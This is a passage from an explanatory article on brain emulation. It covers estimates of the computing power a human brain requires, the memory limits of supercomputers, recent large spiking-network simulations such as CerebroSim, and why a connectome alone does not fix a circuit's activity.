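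Both models leave out neuromodulation and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which may also take part in signalling. They also leave out long-term plasticity, so neither could form a new memory. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a brain emulation whose synapses cannot change to a severely confused person with amnesia. The estimates therefore cover only the computing needed to run a finished model that cannot learn, and exclude the computing needed to fit it to data. More elaborate neurons could also need hundreds of compartments each.

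### Matching what a brain can do

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods in his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

His mechanistic method, to which he gives the most weight, counts the signals that pass between cells. He reasons that processes inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore or summarise the rest. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, spikes pass through synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these events, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He then allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires. The upper end is enough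 to simulate a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the firing calculations also total 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This leaves out learning and the brain's other ways of signalling, such as hormones, glia and electric fields. Carlsmith accepts that they may affect how well a brain works, but doubts that they add much to the computing power needed. Most of them are slower than spikes, less precisely aimed or less common, so a model could update them less often. Several of the experts agreed with him about learning, though not all did. Learning could still make his estimate too low, since he also says that neuroscientists don't know enough about how the brain learns to rule out a process that takes a lot of computation.

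In his functional method, Carlsmith follows Moravec and scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can do. He thinks Moravec's figure for the retina was too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, for example, and signal when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But these networks may use far more arithmetic than the job requires.

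Carlsmith also makes an estimate based on the visual cortex, starting with a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The program needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, about as fast as a person can. He then has to guess how much more computing it would need to match a person, and what share of the brain's capacity does the same job. His middle guesses, which he calls "very made-up", are 100 times more computing and 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Together they give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

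The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to estimate an upper bound. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an ideal computer with the same supply could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Matching a brain could in principle take more, because the brain need not compute with anything like FLOPs, and in theory a computation can avoid most erasures. Still, several experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

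Carlsmith's communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. He reports an estimate that AI Impacts made this way but did not check it himself.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | spikes and firing decisions | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
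| Functional | image classification and the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | energy needed to erase information | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | traffic between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. On a logarithmic scale, 10¹⁵ is the middle of his mechanistic range. He leans towards the lower half because neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. The brain also evolved with slow, unreliable parts and limited energy, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. Finally, applying the same kind of counting to a computer chip can overestimate how much computing the chip does.

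At the 2020 prices above, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100,000. Carlsmith's estimate only has to be large enough for some program that can do the brain's tasks by any method, so $100,000 is not an estimate of the cost of emulating a brain. He compares this to studying a steel bridge to work out how many bricks would make a bridge. That many bricks might be enough to cross the river, but they wouldn't make a copy of the steel bridge, and a cleverer design might need fewer.

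An emulation must also reproduce internal workings that a better program could skip. For example, a pocket calculator adds two numbers in one operation, but simulating every transistor in the calculator as it adds them takes a great many. So Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ does not contradict the 10²² that Sandberg and Bostrom give for compartments with ion channels. Copying a brain is meant to avoid having to find the software that the lower number depends on, but it requires more computing and a great deal more measurement.

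### A million times higher

Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher, put the requirement at no less than 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's preferred figure. He concluded that machines would probably not overtake human intelligence this century. His argument starts from dendritic spikes, which are local voltage spikes in a neuron's branches. These spikes can open channels in neighbouring branches and amplify the signals there. Dettmers compares this to how a convolutional network, a kind of artificial network common in image recognition, combines nearby parts of an image. He concludes that a single neuron does about as much as a small convolutional network.

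His total is the product of:

- 86 billion neurons
- 200 time steps per second
- 10,000 synapses per neuron, each over 5 recent time steps
- 250 dendritic branches per neuron, each also over 5 recent time steps.

He knew that ordinary brain simulations use arithmetic that needs much less computing power, but he rejected it because their makers settle for activity that statistically resembles a brain's, without storing anything meaningful such as a memory. Convolutions need more computing power, but engineers know how to train them. He also left out gene regulation, protein signalling, electrical synapses and glia, so he thought the true figure was higher still.

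*Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021) objects to multiplying synapses by branches, which means doing a separate calculation for every pairing, although each synapse sits on only one branch and most pairs don't interact directly. A program could process the 10,000 synapses, then combine their effects branch by branch, which takes about 10,000 plus 250 steps instead of 2.5 million. It could also store the neuron's current state and update it, as the LIF equation does, instead of comparing every pair of recent moments. And it could skip idle synapses, which are the majority at any given moment. Together these changes cut the total about 50,000-fold, to around 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The essay offers this figure only as an argument against 10²¹ and defers to Carlsmith for an actual estimate.

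The averages are doubtful too. By Dettmers's own account, 50 billion of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with about 15 inputs each. For the overall average to be 10,000, the other neurons would need to average about 24,000.

His total is therefore probably far too high for the mechanisms he included. The mechanisms he left out are harder to dismiss, because nobody has shown how much of the cell's chemistry a model can do without. Carlsmith mentions a deep network that researchers trained in 2020 to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and scaling it up to the brain could also give about 10²¹. But this shows only that so much computation is enough, and a simpler model might make the same predictions with less.

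### Memory and the memory wall

FLOP/s measure arithmetic, but a computer must also fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. A human brain model with 10¹⁴ synapses needs 400 terabytes of memory if it stores 4 bytes per synapse, and 800 if it stores 8. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes, 4 for where the connection leads and 4 for the synapse's state, but got 8,000 terabytes because they assumed ten times as many synapses. Their allowance is slightly too small, because 4 bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, and identifying each of the brain's 86 billion takes 5.

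The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of memory and performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is enough to hold the model and do the arithmetic for even its time-driven version. But its processors would spend most of their time waiting for data, because a time-driven program with steps of 0.1 milliseconds has to read all 400 terabytes 10,000 times a second, or 4 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second.

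On the Nvidia H100 processors in xAI's cluster, a brain model would be limited far more by memory than by arithmetic. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOP/s, holds 80 gigabytes and reads its memory at a little over 3 terabytes per second. The model would need about 1,000 of them to do the arithmetic, 5,000 to hold the synapses and 1.2 million to read the synapses fast enough.

If each neuron fires once a second, an event-driven program reads each synapse once a second, which about 120 processors could manage. Holding the data still takes 5,000 processors, so the main limits are memory and the links between processors. The links matter because a neuron on one processor has synapses on many others, and its spikes have to reach them all in time.

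Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic and data movement the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues cite these rates of improvement for every two years:

| | Improvement every two years | Improvement over 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3 times | about 59,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast a processor reads its memory) | 1.6 times | about 110 times |
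| Interconnect bandwidth (how fast processors exchange data) | 1.4 times | about 29 times |

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

This helps explain why expert opinion has reversed. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected storage to be manageable and processing to be the more serious obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth as the main hardware limits for mammal-sized models.

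It also weakens forecasts that follow the price of arithmetic. Kurzweil allowed about eight years for a thousandfold improvement. At the rates in the table, that improvement takes about 13 years for arithmetic, 29 for memory bandwidth and 41 for interconnects. A project with more money can shorten the wait for memory bandwidth by buying more processors, since each has its own memory, but it then has more processors to connect.

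Neuromorphic chips could avoid part of the problem because they keep memory close to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth chip had room for a million neurons and 256 million synapses in 2014. Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is 16 times as many neurons as a mouse brain has, but only a little over half as many synapses.

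## What the largest brain simulations have run

Supercomputers can now run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, provided the neurons are simple. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the Digital Brain, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) in China. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses, run on LineShine, a newer Chinese supercomputer. GeekWire (2025) reported that a Japanese and American team had used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse. That model has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as either of the other two, but each neuron is far more detailed.

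| | Digital Brain | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) | hundreds of compartments per neuron | LIF |
| Hardware | 14,012 GPUs | 145,728 nodes | 18,432 nodes |
| Time needed to simulate one second | 65 to 119 seconds | up to 32 seconds | not reported |
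| Compared with | one man's brain scans and picture ratings | no comparison reported | no recordings; the team inspected plots of 5,638 neurons |

Researchers at RIKEN, the Japanese institute that helped develop the Fugaku supercomputer, presented a simulation of 45 billion neurons in 2022, before the Digital Brain. RIKEN calls the 2022 simulation the first model of roughly human size.

### A human-sized model from one man's scans

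Nobody has a connectome of a human brain, so Lu and colleagues started from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, one of the paper's authors. They divided his brain into 23,863 cubes, called voxels, each 3 millimetres on a side, and gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. To connect the voxels, they used a form of MRI that tracks how water diffuses along nerve fibres. This gives a rough estimate of how strongly two voxels are linked, but can't show which way the signals travel or where any single synapse is. The team turned these estimates into probabilities and used them to choose each neuron's partners at random. Within each voxel of the cortex, the connections between layers follow data from cats.

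Simulated neurons in the cortex received an average of 1,000 inputs each, and those in the cerebellum 100. Lu and colleagues note that the real number can be as high as 10,000. These averages imply about 24 trillion connections, half the stated total. The stated total probably counts each connection twice, because each one acts through two types of receptor.

The model took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, and 119 seconds when they averaged 30. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) give the machine's peak speed as 1.26 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in *Digital Twin Brain*, an earlier account of the same run. That is roughly 40 times the highest estimate given above for updating a human brain's worth of LIF neurons, so if arithmetic were the only limit, the model should have run faster than real time. But the GPUs spent much of their time reading scattered synapse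 data from memory and waiting for spikes from one another. Their memory also limited how many neurons each one could hold.

Even so, it was a large improvement. The same account lists a 2014 run on Japan's K computer, with 1.86 billion neurons, that needed 41 minutes for each simulated second. (That run used time steps a tenth as long, which accounts for part of the difference.)

### More detail in a smaller brain

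The Fugaku team used its computing power to make its simulation detailed. It took the properties of the neurons from the Allen Institute's database of mouse cell types, and the connections between 86 regions from the institute's atlas of the mouse brain. The individual connections between neurons did not come from a connectome here either.

The model divides every neuron into a tree of hundreds of compartments. According to the simulator's website, Neulite, the neurons are "perisomatic", meaning that the ion channels that produce spikes sit around the cell body. The branches carry voltage passively, so even this model leaves out the dendritic spikes on which Dettmers based his estimate.

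A simpler model of similar size gives a rough idea of how much computing power the mouse model's detail required. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 visual areas of the macaque monkey's cortex with 24 billion synapses, nearly as many as the mouse model. Their model used point neurons, fitted on 32 GPUs and ran about 15 times slower than real time, while the mouse model needed most of Fugaku and ran up to 32 times slower than real time. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the mouse model at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when much smaller.

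### CerebroSim, step by step

CerebroSim builds its model in much the same way as the Digital Brain. It uses scans to set the number of neurons in each of 19,968 voxels and the probability of a connection between any two voxels. It then divides the 86 billion LIF neurons among 294,912 processes, or about 290,000 neurons each. In every time step, each process updates its neurons, sends out their spikes, and adds the spikes it receives to the right target neurons. Updating the neurons is easy, and most of the engineering went into sending the spikes and adding them to their targets.

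Few neurons fire in any one step, so each process has few spikes to send, but it sends them to about 19,000 other processes on average, in messages that average 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, and messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages that share the next stop on their route. The process at that stop unpacks the bundle, keeps the messages meant for it, and repacks the rest to send on.

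Spikes take time to travel along a real axon, so the model gives each connection a delay, which averages about 76 time steps. If a neuron fires at step 100 and the delay is 76, the target doesn't need the spike until step 176. CerebroSim first sends the spikes that are due at once, then uses spare network capacity to send later ones early, while the processors are still calculating. The receiving process holds each early spike until it is due, so the simulation's result doesn't change. In tests, bundling and early sending together made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version that used standard communication software.

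Each process splits the work of delivering spikes among several threads that run at the same time. If two threads add a spike to the same neuron simultaneously, one of the additions can be lost. The usual remedy is to make one thread wait. CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron to one thread, and only that thread may change it.

A simulation program normally stores the target, strength and delay of each synapse. CerebroSim can instead recalculate them when needed, using a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, or seed, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. When a neuron fires, the program makes a seed from the neuron's identification number and a few other values, and the generator uses it to produce the neuron's list of targets, strengths and delays. The program delivers the spike, discards the list, and produces an identical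 one the next time the neuron fires.

Feng and colleagues tested two ways to reduce memory use on 144 nodes, with a model of 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 22%. They do not say whether the full run regenerated or stored its synapses.

The full run sustained 24.44 petaFLOPS, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Each node has a peak speed of 120.6 teraFLOPS (1.206 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s), so the comparison is:

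18,432 nodes × 1.206 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at peak

2.444 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.1%

LineShine can run far faster on problems that suit it. It sustained 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack, the benchmark that ranks supercomputers, according to People's Daily Online's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). The mouse simulation also ran far below its machine's benchmark speed. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.31 petaFLOPS for it, under 2% of Fugaku's Linpack result.

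Arithmetic was therefore not the limit. Memory access slowed the delivery of spikes, as it did in the Digital Brain. A larger machine still helps. Feng and colleagues' whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes. They don't report how much brain time they simulated, so readers can't calculate from the paper how much slower than real time the model ran.

### Random connections and no memories

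The seed method works only because the individual connections contain so little information. The scans give at most one number for each pair of voxels. With 19,968 voxels, that is about 400 million numbers for 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000 synapses. A general scheme for the wiring inside a voxel adds a little more information. Random draws determine the rest, so a different seed would give a brain with the same overall layout but completely different synapses.

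A real brain's wiring can't be compressed in this way. When two neurons strengthen their connection because a person has learned something, the change depends on that person's history. No seed chosen in advance will reproduce it, so a program would have to store the new strength. CerebroSim has no such changes to store because its synapses never change. The Digital Brain and the mouse cortex model also lack plasticity. None of the three contains anything that a person or a mouse has learned, and none could learn while running.

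LineShine probably had enough memory to store learned synaptic strengths, since 100 trillion of them need only 400 terabytes and the nodes in the full run had about 10,600 terabytes in total. Feng and colleagues say they left plasticity out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

A similar project is under way at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. Golosio and colleagues estimate that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would fit on JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer. They reached this estimate by having a few processors build their share of a large network without running it. Markus Diesmann, who leads the project, argues that size matters because large networks behave differently from small ones. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex is more sceptical. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human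 Brain on Supercomputer*, quotes him as saying that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". The two views are compatible, because researchers can use a random network of realistic size to study the effects of size, such as how activity spreads or when it becomes unstable, but not to find out what a particular brain knows.

### What the teams compared their models with

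Lu and colleagues checked their software most thoroughly. They embedded a small test network in the large one, ran the same test network separately on ordinary processors, and found that the spikes came at identical times. This shows that the program solved its equations consistently, but not that they were the right equations.

The researchers compared the model with a brain using functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses until its predicted signals followed those from Feng's brain at rest. The average correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because they fitted the model to those same signals, the correlation doesn't show that it can predict new ones. They also fitted only a small version, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and used the results to set the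 strengths in the full model. fMRI is also an imprecise test, because a voxel in the model's cortex has about 834,000 neurons, and many different patterns of spikes among them would produce the same signal.

Lu and colleagues then simulated a task. In each of 30 trials, Feng looked at a picture for three seconds and rated how pleasant it was from 0 to 10. The model cannot take pictures as input, so they worked out what input would reproduce the activity recorded in Feng's primary visual cortex and fed it into the same part of the model. The correlation there was 0.98 because they had fitted it. The average correlation was about 0.5 across the whole brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual area tended to match better, which suggests that the scans helped route signals to roughly the right places.

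The ratings also came from outside the model. Lu and colleagues trained a separate statistical formula to relate Feng's own brain activity to his ratings, then applied it to the model's activity. The results had a correlation of 0.575 with his real ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. This is evidence that the model preserved some information about his response, but a human brain, not the model, had processed what he saw.

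The announcements of the mouse cortex model describe activity at rest and mention no comparison with recordings from mice. Arkhipov told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He listed plasticity, neuromodulation and detailed sensory input as missing, and said that all three needed much more data than anyone has.

CerebroSim has the weakest check of the three. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, under two settings meant to represent an epileptic brain and a healthy one. The epileptic version fired in more irregular clusters, broadly as expected, but the researchers did not compare either plot with recordings from a patient. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals.

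None of the three teams showed its model performing a cognitive task.

### What more computing power would still buy

Even so, there is still a good argument that computing power is a bottleneck. Researchers have to run a model many times to find the right settings, and a model that learns needs a long period of simulated time to do so. Both are very slow on today's machines.

The Digital Brain gives an idea of the cost of fitting. Lu and colleagues' method runs several copies of the model with different settings, compares each copy's predicted signals with the scan, and moves the settings towards those that match better. The resting scan had 400 images taken 0.8 seconds apart, so it covered 320 seconds. At 65 times slower than life, one full-sized copy would need:

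320 × 65 = 20,800 seconds, or about 5.8 hours

If the method used 100 copies of the model and the whole machine ran them one after another, a single pass through the scan would take 24 days. That would fit one version of the model to one short scan of one person, which is probably why the team fitted a version with 1/430 of the neurons instead.

Simulations of learning have to cover even longer periods. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) say in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that studies of long-term plasticity need to follow a network for hours or days of brain time. Modellers would like to run such networks 100 times faster than real time.

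| Speed | One simulated day takes | One simulated year takes |
|---|---|---|
| 65 times slower than life (Digital Brain at its fastest) | 65 days | 65 years |
| 32 times slower (mouse cortex on Fugaku) | 32 days | 32 years |
| 100 times faster (the modellers' goal) | 14 minutes | 3.7 days |

At the Digital Brain's speed, simulating a child's first five years would take 325 years. It would actually take longer, because the program would also have to update the synapses as they changed. Buying a hundred machines could speed up fitting, because separate copies of the simulation can run side by side, but it would not speed up a single life, in which each moment depends on the one before.

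Computing power limits what researchers can try, and Moravec's point about trial and error applies here too. With a fast enough machine, they could test rival plasticity rules on a large brain model and see which led to sensible behaviour. But they can start with a much smaller model than a human brain, since a network the size of a fly's brain already fits on a single GPU. A learning rule that fails at that scale is unlikely to be worth running for 65 years on a supercomputer. Until researchers have rules and measurements that work at a small scale, a faster machine would mostly let them run poorly understood models for longer.

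### Neuromorphic chips as an answer to the speed problem

Neuromorphic chips might make brain simulations much faster because they reduce the need to move data. Current examples are SpiNNaker2, which uses large numbers of small processors, and Intel's Loihi 2, the chip inside Hala Point. Lu and colleagues think such machines may be able to run large-scale simulations, but say the machines lack the resources for a whole human brain and would not handle its uneven long-range connections well.

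Specialised chips can also restrict the model. Schöfmann and colleagues note that the original SpiNNaker was designed for 1-millisecond time steps, and at first ran 20 times slower than real time on a standard test network that needed 0.1-millisecond steps. Later work on that particular network brought it up to real time. The first Loihi chip limited the types of neuron, the delays and the precision of the synapses.

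Their own solution used four commercial AI chips from the British company Graphcore, which have fast memory beside each processor core but can run any neuron model. These ran the same test network 22.7 times faster than real time, a record. At that speed, a simulated day takes just over an hour. But the network represents only one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The simulation was slower on eight chips, running at most 15.6 times faster than real time. At the same number of synapses per chip, a model as large as CerebroSim's would need about 1.3 million chips.

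## Why the same wiring can produce different activity

The human-sized simulations drew their connections at random because nobody has a human connectome. A connectome would supply the real connections, but to run its grid of synapse counts as a model, a programmer would still have to add numbers that the grid doesn't contain. Different choices of these numbers can make the same network behave in quite different ways.

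### What a grid of synapse counts leaves out

| Missing from the grid | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | how far one incoming spike moves the receiving neuron's voltage |
| Sign, where the transmitter or its effect is uncertain | whether a connection excites the receiving neuron or inhibits it |
| Delay | whether spikes from different senders arrive together and add up |
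| Ion channels | whether a neuron stays silent without input, fires steadily or fires in bursts |
| Gap junctions | which neurons affect each other directly, including pairs with no chemical synapse |
| Neuromodulators | the strength of synapses and the firing style of neurons, for seconds to hours |
| Glia | possibly the signalling between neurons; nobody knows how much of this a model needs |
| Plasticity rules | how the connections themselves change with experience |

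The earlier three-spike example for the fly neuron showed that the sign and timing of a neuron's inputs can determine whether it fires, even when every connection has 12 synapses.

Gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically, are hard to see in electron microscope images, and the fly connectomes lack them. Eve Marder, who studies the circuits of crabs and lobsters at Brandeis University, notes in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that some neurons connect both electrically and chemically. A model with only the chemical synapses therefore misses many parallel routes through a circuit. Connections also change with experience, which Adriane Otopalik of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter is "what makes a brain a brain". A connectome captures a single moment, so it doesn't directly record these changes.

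Of the properties that can make the same wiring behave differently, synapse strength is the one microscopes come closest to measuring, but counting synapses is not enough. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* cites recordings that Markram and colleagues made from pairs of neurons in rat cortex. The size of the response varied 20-fold between pairs and was only weakly related to the number of synapses. Their simulations attributed most of the variation to how reliably each synapse released its transmitter. But the dye in the cells hid the details of the synapses, so differences in synapse size could also have contributed.

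Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, measured the size and strength of synapses in the same cells. According to the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, the researchers inserted glass electrodes into two neighbouring neurons in a slice of mouse cortex, made one fire and recorded the response in the other. They filled both cells with dye, found every place where the two touched, and used an electron microscope to identify which of these were synapses and measure them. Strength increased linearly with size. A connectome made with an electron microscope already contains the images needed to measure size, so a modeller could replace a count of 12 synapses with 12 individual weights.

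This is good evidence against the idea that wiring maps can never yield synaptic strengths, but it comes from one type of cell in one region, in a slice in a dish that lacked the changing chemistry of a live brain. Even if we knew the strengths, we couldn't tell what a neuron does from its strongest synapses alone. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Scholl and colleagues found no relation between a synapse's strength and whether it preferred the same angle as the neuron, whether they judged strength by the size of the synapse or by the volume of the spine, the small bump on the dendrite where the synapse sits. A model would have to add up all of a cell's inputs to predict its preference.

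### Two neurons and three behaviours

Take two neurons, A and B. Each makes 12 inhibitory synapses onto the other, and each receives enough steady input to fire 30 spikes a second if left alone. To keep the arithmetic short, this model tracks firing rates instead of voltages:

rate of A = 30 − w × (rate of B)

rate of B = 30 − w × (rate of A)

A rate can't fall below zero. The number w is the strength of the inhibition, which the count of 12 does not determine.

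If w is 0.5, both neurons settle at 20 spikes a second, because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. Small disturbances die out. If something raises A to 22, B drops to 19, which brings A back to 20.5, and the two soon return to 20.

If w is 2, the rates balance at 10 each, but any small disturbance grows. Suppose A rises to 11. B then falls to 8, A climbs to 14, B falls to 2, A climbs to 26, and B goes silent while A fires at 30. If B had risen first, B would have ended up firing at 30 and A would have gone silent. The pair works as a switch, and its state is a simple memory of which neuron rose first.

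With w still at 2, the pair can produce a rhythm if both neurons have an ion channel that lowers their drive as they fire. The drive falls by 10 spikes a second for every second a neuron fires, and recovers at the same pace while it is silent. At first A fires and B is silent. After 1.5 seconds A's rate has dropped from 30 to 15, and its inhibition of B, 2 × 15, only just cancels B's drive of 30. A moment later B begins to fire. That inhibits A, so A inhibits B less, and soon B is firing and A is silent. After another 1.5 seconds they swap back, which gives the rhythm a period of 3 seconds. A channel that acted twice as fast would halve the period.

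So the same wiring diagram can produce steady firing, a switch or a rhythm, depending on one synaptic strength and one ion channel. Physiologists have built a similar pair from two living crustacean neurons that don't normally connect, using a computer to inject the currents that mutual inhibitory synapses would have produced. The neurons fired in alternation. Changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or the amount of one ion current in one of the cells greatly altered the period of the rhythm.

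### Twenty million versions of a lobster's circuit

Different parameters can also produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. The best-known evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomach in crabs and lobsters. In its pyloric rhythm, neurons called PD, LP and PY fire bursts in sequence, repeating about every 1.5 seconds.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven inhibitory synapses. They gave the four synapses onto PD and LP five possible strengths each and the three onto PY six. The strengths ran from zero to a level that overrides almost everything else the receiving neuron does. They also chose five versions of PD, five of LP and six of PY, with different amounts of the same ion channels. Then they simulated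 every combination:

(5⁴ × 6³) × (5 × 5 × 6) = 135,000 × 150 = 20,250,000 circuits

Zero strength means no synapse, so not all of these circuits have quite the same wiring. About 4.8 million have all seven connections.

One comparison of five circuits kept every synapse at the same strength and changed only the neurons, so a connectome with perfect synaptic strengths would have been identical for all five. Their activity still differed. In the first circuit, LP fired continuously and the other two neurons stayed silent. The second fired irregular bursts. In the third, PY fired only every second cycle, and in the fourth, LP and PY fired in the wrong order. The fifth produced the normal sequence.

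Prinz and colleagues compared the circuits with recordings of 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. A circuit passed if all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range. Only 452,516 circuits (2.2%) passed, but they varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Even among circuits whose rhythms agreed to within 10% on every feature, most synapses covered the whole range of strengths.

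The model is simplified, treating each neuron as a single compartment, so the exact percentages don't matter much. But living animals also vary. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements showing that individual ion currents in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals.

Degeneracy may make a brain easier to copy, because the copy may not need every parameter to be exactly right. It also makes the copy harder to check, because two models can produce the same normal rhythm but behave differently when conditions change. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* randomly altered the parameters of 100 versions of the same circuit, all of which had produced a normal rhythm. Some versions tolerated the changes much better than others, but in all 100, changing the ion channels disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synapses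 did. This is a problem for connectomics, since electron microscopes show the synapses but not the channels. Part of the difference may be because the study altered 27 channel parameters and only seven synaptic ones.

Mammalian models show degeneracy too. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation in Heterogeneous Dentate Gyrus Networks* found 47 working versions of a circuit from the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. Their synaptic strengths varied greatly, and in one version an entire class of cells never fired. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* trained models of cortex to match recorded activity, with and without a requirement that their synaptic strengths follow measured values. Both kinds matched the recorded firing rates about equally well, with similarity scores of 0.70 and 0.73, but they differed in which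 cells connected strongly. With the requirement, excitatory cells in the upper layers connected more strongly to cells that preferred the same direction of movement, whereas without it, cells that preferred different angles connected more strongly. The activity recordings alone could not have shown which pattern was right.

### Chemicals that reconfigure a fixed circuit

The parameters also change within one animal. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and the many small proteins called neuropeptides spread beyond the synapse where a cell releases them, and some reach the brain through the blood. An electron microscope can't show which cells they affect.

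In the stomatogastric ganglion, every neuron and every synapse responds to modulators. A synapse visible in the images may have no effect until the right modulator arrives, and a neuron that fired steadily may start firing in bursts. Some neurons switch from the pyloric rhythm to the gastric mill rhythm, which drives the stomach's teeth, so the two circuits have no fixed boundary. The wiring limits which patterns the ganglion can produce, and which of them occurs depends on its chemistry at the time.

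Several different changes can also have the same visible effect. Modellers simulated five neurons, in which two fired in a fast rhythm, two fired in a slow one, and a fifth between the pairs followed the slow pair. They could switch the fifth neuron to the fast rhythm by weakening any one of three things: the gap junctions, the chemical synapses onto that neuron, or the inhibition within each pair. Someone who saw only the switch could not tell which change had caused it.

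The vertebrate retina also produces different output by day and by night with the same wiring. Around dawn, certain retinal cells release dopamine, which closes gap junctions along the pathway from the rods, the light sensors used at night. This reduces the rods' influence on what the eye sends to the brain. Neural activity in the brain as a whole varies with attention, arousal and hunger (Park, de Polavieja and colleagues, 2026, *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*). A model fitted to a calm, well-fed animal may therefore be wrong about the same animal when it is agitated or hungry.

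### How far a few recordings go

If wiring alone doesn't determine the activity, modellers can try to predict it by also recording some of the neurons. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how many they would need, using pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network represents the brain, and a "student" network has the same connections but lacks the teacher's values for individual neurons, such as gain (how strongly a neuron responds to input) and bias (how active it is without input).

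In a simple network of this kind, the activity of neuron i is

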